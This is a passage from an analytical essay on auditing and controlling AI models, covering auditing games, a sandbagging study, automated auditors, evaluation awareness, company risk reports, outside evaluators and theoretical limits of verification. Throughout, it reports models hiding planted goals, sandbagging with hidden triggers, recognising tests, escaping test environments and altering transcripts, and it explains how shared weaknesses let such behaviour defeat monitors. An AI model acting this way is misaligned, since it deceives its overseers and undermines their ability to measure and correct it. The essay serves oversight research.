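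Researchers choose the weights so that the score is high when a model is being deceptive and low when it is honest, then watch the score on new text. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

These tools could in principle reveal an aim that the model has never acted on. But a probe detects whatever distinguished the deceptive examples from the honest ones in its training data, which may not be deception. The theorems about undetectable backdoors also make it unlikely that any method will catch everything, so only experiments can show how often audits succeed.

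### One hidden aim and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the secret aim of getting high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They invented most of these flaws for the experiment. One invented flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. It also avoided admitting its aim when asked.

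Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could study the model's weights and search its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

The fourth team's failure is worrying because many outside auditors are in a similar position, but one team's failure is weak evidence. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The winning teams also benefited from training data that contained documents describing the invented flaws, whereas a real model that picked up a bad aim by accident might have no such documents behind it. And because every team examined the same faulty model, the game couldn't measure how often auditors would wrongly judge a sound model to be faulty.

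### Five models, three of them innocent

In a later auditing game, the UK's AISI and its partners studied sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its true abilities (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A sandbagging model could fail a test for dangerous abilities and so avoid the safeguards that passing would have triggered. The game also included models that did not sandbag.

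A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, doing worse on some tests unless a hidden trigger was present. The trigger let the red team confirm that these models had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team had made them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

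| Model | What it really was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

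Without training, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three innocent models and judged only Cedar fit to deploy. With training, it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Cedar fooled the team because it had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The probes did better than reading transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models. But they also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

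Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This use of training resembles Goldwasser and colleagues' handwashing, which deals with a flaw without finding it. Taylor and colleagues recommend training as a short-term measure, and it may be all that a developer needs to find out what a model can do. But it doesn't show why the model was underperforming or whether it has other hidden behaviours.

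The blue team might have done better with more time. It never trained Yew or gave any model a demonstration of the hacking challenges, and later analysis suggests that these steps would have cleared Yew and caught Oak. The game had only one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model. The red team also trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so they didn't need to plan it in writing. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal what it was doing, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

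### Automated auditors

Small games like these can't establish a success rate, so researchers have begun building larger collections of faulty models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its planted behaviour. An AI agent audits the models, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools.

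The agent did best with tools that examine only behaviour, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped. But tools that gave good evidence on their own often didn't help the agent reach the right answer. Similarly, AISI's blue team had useful probe results but didn't act on them. The training method also mattered a great deal. Models that learned their behaviour from written documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and further training not to confess made auditing harder still.

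All 56 models in the benchmark have something to find, so it doesn't test whether an auditor can recognise when there is nothing to find. That is a serious omission, given how the blue team treated Baobab, Maple and Yew.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit measures how a model behaves during the audit. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over, so the official measurements were accurate for the test but didn't show how much the cars polluted on the road. Test scenarios for language models often look artificial, so a model can also recognise a test and change its behaviour, even if nobody programmed it to. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

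The easiest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to count how often it says it might be in one. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and reported the result in the system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests. The model made such remarks in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. That figure is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

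Researchers can use interpretability to make a model less likely to recognise a test. They look for activation patterns that seem to represent "this is a test", suppress them, and run the test again. When Anthropic tried this on Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests, which suggests that recognising them had improved its behaviour. But the method depends on finding the right pattern, and suppressing it may disturb other things the model represents.

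If developers train a model to stop remarking on tests, it may still notice them and only stop writing that down. Training can also make the tests themselves less informative. Cotra (2026) of METR observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

Audits still have some value even though models can recognise tests. The four hacking incidents at Anthropic came from tests, and so did the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But a bad result is now much stronger evidence than a good one. It shows that the model can misbehave, whereas a good result may mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test.

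### Anthropic's argument for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a company combines audits with safeguards to justify using a powerful model. Its section on misalignment mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. It considers harms such as a model sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers, or corrupting decisions inside a government. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February.

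The expected harm from any kind of misalignment depends on how likely the model is to have it, how much damage it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Five of the argument's eight claims cover these quantities for different kinds of misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | Claim based mainly on tests and observed behaviour | Claim based mainly on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Catastrophe is likely to be mitigated |
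| Unknown and severe, but only in certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Catastrophe is likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Catastrophe is only somewhat likely to be mitigated |

The last row is the worst case, a model with bad aims in nearly everything it does, and it is where Anthropic has the least confidence in its safeguards. If "somewhat likely" means that safeguards would stop six such catastrophes in ten, they would reduce the risk to 40 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. That reduction is too small to make up for an audit that understated the danger tenfold, so in the worst case the argument for safety depends mostly on the claim that the misalignment doesn't exist.

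Anthropic gives four reasons for that claim: its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training misaligned ones, its analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Only the assessment is an audit of the models in question. Two of the other reasons support no more than "somewhat unlikely", so Anthropic has to combine the four to reach "very unlikely". If each line of evidence independently missed a misaligned model half the time, all four would miss it about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). If they all had the same weakness, the figure could be as high as 50 per cent.

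An alignment assessment and a monitor may well fail for the same reason. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the methods people use to oversee them. The rest of the argument depends on this claim in both columns of the table, because a model that could deceive an alignment assessment might also get past a monitor. Multiplying a small chance of misalignment by a small chance that safeguards fail is reassuring only if the same ability wouldn't raise both chances.

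The two remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and that the risk of somebody deliberately planting misalignment is low. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights other disclosures, including that Anthropic had exposed models' chain of thought to grading during training. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make its chain of thought less reliable evidence for auditors and monitors.

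### METR agrees, for a different reason

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

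The reviewers accepted the conclusion but not most of the argument for it. A model can be safe because it isn't capable of serious harm. Its safety is then no evidence about whether it would try to cause harm, and the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

It is also getting harder to establish that a model's abilities are limited. In June METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions or focused on the wrong measures of success. Those are reasonable grounds if the model was trying, but AISI's game showed how hard it can be for evaluators to tell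 whether a model is trying.

The October review was itself limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions. After hearing from the company, the reviewers adjusted some wording and improved part of their method but changed none of their conclusions. The published criticism is sharp enough to suggest that Anthropic wasn't using its veto to protect its reputation. Still, when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows, and the company is most tempted to block a review when the findings are bad.

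### What happens after a finding

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, is the clearest recent case of an audit changing what a company did. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

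The tests prevented a release because OpenAI owned the model and hadn't yet given it to anyone. If OpenAI had already published the weights, the same finding would have been only a warning. One shelved model also can't show how many faulty models pass the same tests.

Audit findings can also lead to little action. Anthropic attributed the hacking incidents involving its models to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It acknowledged that it had already described both problems in earlier system cards. The audits had found the faults, but the company kept running models with those faults in tests where, because of a mistake, the models could reach the internet.

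Outside reviews have mostly led to changes in documents. In March, after receiving a revised version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) expected the company to update the report. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic prepared changes to the text. Better reports are useful, but neither review gave METR the power to restrict a model.

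A company could bind itself to act on such findings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic has moved away from this. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, since a company that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful rival. But the change lets the people with the most to gain from continuing decide how to respond to a worrying audit.

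### Evaluators inside the company

METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly. Anthropic shared drafts and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

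In October Anthropic went much further and let six METR employees work in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gives them equipment and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can still require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

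Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for this arrangement. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators who see that information can share reasoned conclusions without publishing all of it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and wants them to report incidents, examine how models are trained as well as the finished models, and check that companies keep their safety commitments.

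The blind tests support giving evaluators more access, since the only team that failed in Marks and colleagues' game was the one with less access. Preparing for outside scrutiny can also uncover problems, as when Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has about 35 people, while Anthropic has thousands. It takes no cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding back to investors in Anthropic, but admits that part of this argument is conjecture. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR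 has.

Of these problems, METR's lack of authority matters most for controlling a model, though Gyges treats it as the least important. Friendship and funding might make METR's judgement too kind, but its October review gives little sign of that. Replacing METR with a large, completely independent organisation would fix those problems, but the new evaluators still couldn't stop a model from running. Banks have to take a supervisor's findings seriously because a regulator with legal powers can enforce them. METR acknowledged a similar limit in its pilot study of four AI companies, which it described as "not designed to provide robust accountability".

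Cotra doubts that auditors have much to verify yet, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Scientists elsewhere could then judge both the evidence and the evaluators for themselves. This would partly answer doubts about METR's independence, because readers wouldn't have to rely on its opinion.

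The first results of closer access have fallen well short of that, given how much evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and could disclose that there were redactions.

### The power to keep a model off the market

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic can ask METR to leave its offices, but the AI Act applies to the company for as long as it sells models in Europe.

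The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Even with a legal right to examine a model, the Commission's evaluators will have the same difficulty as everyone else's in distinguishing a Cedar from a Yew. If the Commission acted on every flag, it would ban many harmless models.

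Restricting sales also misses some of the danger. Anthropic argues in its risk report that its own use of its models is more likely to cause a catastrophe than customers' use, and it has no plans to release Model 2. The break-in at Hugging Face likewise happened during testing, before any sale. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such testing because of its exemption for research.

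## How far does control depend on verification, and verification on control?

The European Commission can keep a model off the market, but it depends on evaluators to find out which models are dangerous. METR has evaluators but no power to restrict a model. Many technical safeguards have a similar gap. People need some knowledge to rely on control, and some power over the system to rely on what they have verified. But control and verification don't require each other in full, so this isn't a vicious circle. Control mostly requires knowledge of the safety layer, and verification mostly requires power over the test and later changes to the system.

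### What control needs people to know

Anyone who relies on a safety layer has to know that the layer works and know an upper limit on what the system can do. A valid proof about a gate covers every program, but it assumes that the hardware behaves as described and that there is no other route to the money. If either assumption is false, a more capable program is more likely to find a way around the gate. Uuk and colleagues note that whether safety measures are sufficient depends on the system's capabilities, and that researchers disagree about whether any measures could be sufficient for a highly capable system.

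Control also depends on true records. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety engineering method that treats a controlled system as a loop. A controller sends commands, a sensor reports what happened, and the controller chooses its next command based on its estimate of the system's state. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed or applied for the wrong length of time. If the sensor's report is false, a controller that follows its rules perfectly can still make any of these mistakes.

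METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident had made small-scale alterations to about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. One remedy is to record actions on a separate machine that the agent can't write to, but that machine then becomes part of the trusted base.

Control theory sets a limit on how much accurate reports can help a controller. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Touchette and Lloyd's result that each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce uncertainty about the system's state by at most one bit more than the controller could without it. Suppose a machine is in one of four wrong settings, all equally likely, and each needs a different correction. An operator with no reading will pick the right correction one time in four. One yes-or-no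 reading can raise that to one in two, and two readings can make it certain. But switching the machine off works for all four settings without any reading, which helps explain why limiting a system takes so much less knowledge than steering it.

### What verification needs people to control

A test result describes a system as it was when tested, so it may no longer apply if the system changes itself. For example, a program might order no payments today but replace itself tonight with one that runs a program T on an input I and then orders a payment of £101. Anyone can verify that today's version stays within a £100 budget. Predicting whether tomorrow's version will do so requires knowing whether T ever stops on I, and no method can determine that for every T and I.

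*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* makes a similar argument by applying Rice's theorem to the property "the next version is safe if and only if this one is". It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, which is more than its theorem proves. In the paper's own example, every program that has the desired property loses it at the next change, so the outcome is easy to predict. But the payment program shows that no forecasting method works for every system that modifies itself.

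Control removes the need to predict how future versions of a system will behave, because the developer can keep each new version from running until it has passed a check. This delays updates. If each check takes three weeks and the system would otherwise change every two, then without the delay, each version would be replaced before anyone had finished checking it.

Testers also need control over the test, because they have to decide what the system sees, keep it away from the answers and prevent it from getting outside help. OpenAI's July tests were meant for agents working in isolation, so when the agents began to share discoveries, the tests no longer measured what one agent could do alone. Auditors often read the same transcripts as monitors, so altered transcripts can mislead both.

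When an audit finds a fault, somebody has to be able to act on it, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. How much control people need depends on what they have verified. They need a lot over a model that its developer retrains every few weeks, but almost none over the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which doesn't change after somebody checks it.

### Where the regress stops

If a safety layer needs verifying, so does whatever verifies it. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, describes this as an infinite regress. A proof can't be trusted more than the program or person that checked it. More checks raise confidence but never produce certainty, and the chain of verifiers typically ends with a human, whose workings nobody can verify.

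The regress is worst when each verifier is as complicated as the thing it verifies. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* considers a tower of general AI systems, each supervising the one below it. A supervisor much weaker than the system below it would miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them all would need a supervisor of its own. The top system is therefore uncertified no matter how many systems the tower contains.

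But a verifier can be far simpler than what it checks. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point to Metamath, a system for computer-checked mathematics whose proof checker is only 300 lines long. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. They would let AI systems write programs and proofs but never the checker, so the chain of verification would end at a program short enough for a person to read in an afternoon.

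Even a short program can have faults. Yampolskiy cites estimates of 2.3 to 50 faults per thousand lines of software. At those rates, 300 lines would contain between about one and 15 faults, and a 10,000-line kernel would contain between 23 and 500 before anyone had proved it correct. People can find a handful of faults, as they have with Lean's kernel, but nobody can identify which of a model's billions of weights are mistakes.

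The 300 lines are written in Python, so they run on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor, all of which are far more complicated and also belong to the trusted base. Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. They acknowledge that an attacker could use such defences to disable the hardware.

In practice, the regress stops at a trusted base that people have examined so thoroughly that another check would add little. This favours control, because the base can be much smaller than the system, but only while the system's abilities stay below what the base can withstand. Developers who choose control for this reason have to keep measuring what their models can do, and AISI's sandbagging game showed how a model can make that measurement come out too low.

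### When two safeguards are better than one

Using control and verification together should help, since an audit may find a fault that no gate could detect, and a gate may block an action the auditors didn't anticipate. How much it helps depends on whether the two methods fail for the same reasons.

Suppose an audit and a safety layer each fail to prevent some harm 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that a shared cause defeats both 5 per cent of the time. For each to fail 10 per cent of the time overall, it must also fail for reasons of its own in about 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases. The chance that both fail is then:

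0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3 per cent

The second safeguard cuts the risk by about half, rather than by the nine-tenths expected if the failures were independent. The table extends the calculation to more safeguards, each still failing 10 per cent of the time.

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% shared cause | All fail, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
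| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 5.0% | 1.0% |

If a single cause can make every safeguard fail at once, adding more safeguards can't bring the risk of total failure below the probability of that cause. Two safeguards with a 1 per cent chance of failing together from a shared cause can therefore be much safer than ten with a 5 per cent chance.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven safety techniques, most of which train a model to be safe, could fail for the same reasons. They considered seven conditions that might defeat the techniques, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Three techniques that are easy to adopt, which train a model on feedback from people, from another AI model or from a weaker supervisor, are vulnerable to the same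 five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalised from their safety training in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai base these judgements on theory and earlier studies, not measured failure rates, and describe them as highly uncertain. They left monitoring and safety evaluations out of the comparison, but consider both promising additions because these methods differ so much from training.

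Even so, an audit and a safety layer can share weaknesses. Altered records could defeat both. A jump in ability could too, if it let a model escape a sandbox built for its predecessor and also hide the new ability from testers. A developer might use one AI model to review transcripts for the audit and to monitor live actions, and it would have the same blind spots in each job. Both safeguards might also rely on the same flawed specification. If a proof and a gate cover only the size of payments, neither will catch a program that sends £90 to a fraudster. Managers facing a deadline may also shorten the audit and loosen the monitor's settings.

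Developers can reduce some of these risks with fairly little effort, for example by keeping separate logs or asking different teams to write the two specifications. A jump in the AI system's ability is much harder to prepare for because it could weaken many safeguards at once.

### Proof or enforcement?

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence. Under their plan, powerful chips would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet safety standards, and a DNA synthesis machine would operate only with a proof of safety. They argue mainly that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, whereas a sufficiently capable system may find any flaw that nobody has ruled out. They support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof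 from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

That conclusion is sound for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely, but it doesn't extend to the physical world. If engineers can't prove that a car will stop in time, the theorem implies only that the car crashes in some world consistent with their assumptions, perhaps one with ice on the road, while the real road may be dry. Without a proof, nobody has a guarantee, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that a flaw exists.

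AI systems have since become about as good at finding proofs as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped. The specification and the hardware are further behind, and nobody has a formula for "safe for humans" that a DNA synthesis machine could check. Their plan also relies on control as much as on proof, because a proof about one program can't prevent somebody from running another that has no proof. Preventing that takes a safety layer, which in their plan is a chip that won't run programs without proofs.

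Li and colleagues put enforcement first, though they also consider alignment necessary. They want a control signal to override the agent's task, stop the agent in time, bind it while it is running and stay in force throughout a long job. They also want the system to keep a record that people can inspect. They argue that training shapes what a system does by default, while people need authority over it precisely when that default is unsafe or in dispute. Some interrupted work matters little if the alternative is irreversible harm.

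But Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is a design target, and they haven't built a complete version. One component would have to turn abstract safety requirements into conditions that a computer can check, which is the same specification problem that limits proof. The design also needs verification, because without good records people would struggle to confirm that an intervention had worked.

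Both proposals depend on a checked mechanism that an AI system can't get around. They differ mainly in what the system needs before it can act. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof, while Li and colleagues would require permission for the next action. Requiring permission is much easier to implement for today's agents, but it protects people only against actions that somebody thought to restrict.

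### The argument that neither is possible

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. *On Controllability of AI* supports this partly with a paradox. If someone orders a system to "Disobey!", it can obey only by disobeying, so no system can obey every possible order. This is true but matters little for control, since a lift couldn't obey that order either and its emergency brake still works.

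The trade-off between control and safety is a more serious problem. A system that carries out every order literally is unsafe, because people give careless and harmful orders, but one that acts on its own view of what people would approve of is no longer under their control. Anything in between gives up some safety and some control. *On Controllability of AI* also argues that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one. It cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that the simplest of the most successful regulators of a system must be a model of that system.

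These arguments count against steering much more than against limiting. The traffic-light shield contains no model of the controller behind it, because it only has to exclude a few bad outcomes, not find the best one. Yampolskiy also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can verify and fully control a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. He studies the worst case because he expects progress to force people to face it eventually. That may be right, but it is a forecast about technology and what people choose to build, which no impossibility theorem can settle.

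No method can check every existing system, but *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* argues that engineers can build new ones from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. For example, if every operation keeps total spending within £100, so does any sequence of them. This approach works for properties that still hold when the parts are combined. It helps little with today's language models, which aren't built from proven parts.

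### Does alignment make control easy?

Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary. An aligned system would accept correction whenever its developers intended to correct it, but they could rely on this only if they knew it was aligned. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, and rated none highly for how well its results would apply to real-world use. If researchers can't reliably tell whether a model would deceive people outside the laboratory, they can't establish that it is aligned. It also matters who is supposed to have control, because a model aligned with its developers may refuse its users' instructions.

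Großmann doubts that alignment is a fixed property that anyone could verify. People's values differ and change over time, and widespread use of AI may change them too. A model could pass an alignment test one year and fail it the next, with the same weights, because the standard had changed. Alignment may also disappear when systems work together. Großmann cites an experiment in which organisations of several agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although the models were all trained in the same principles. However, none of the studies in the survey established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

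This is a strong argument against certifying a model as "aligned" once and for all, but a much weaker one against verifying narrow properties. Whether a program has spent more than £100, for example, doesn't depend on changing social norms. Großmann accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. For broader harms, Großmann recommends continuously monitoring how AI affects society and responding quickly when the effects are bad. That would still require records that people could trust and somebody with the power to respond.
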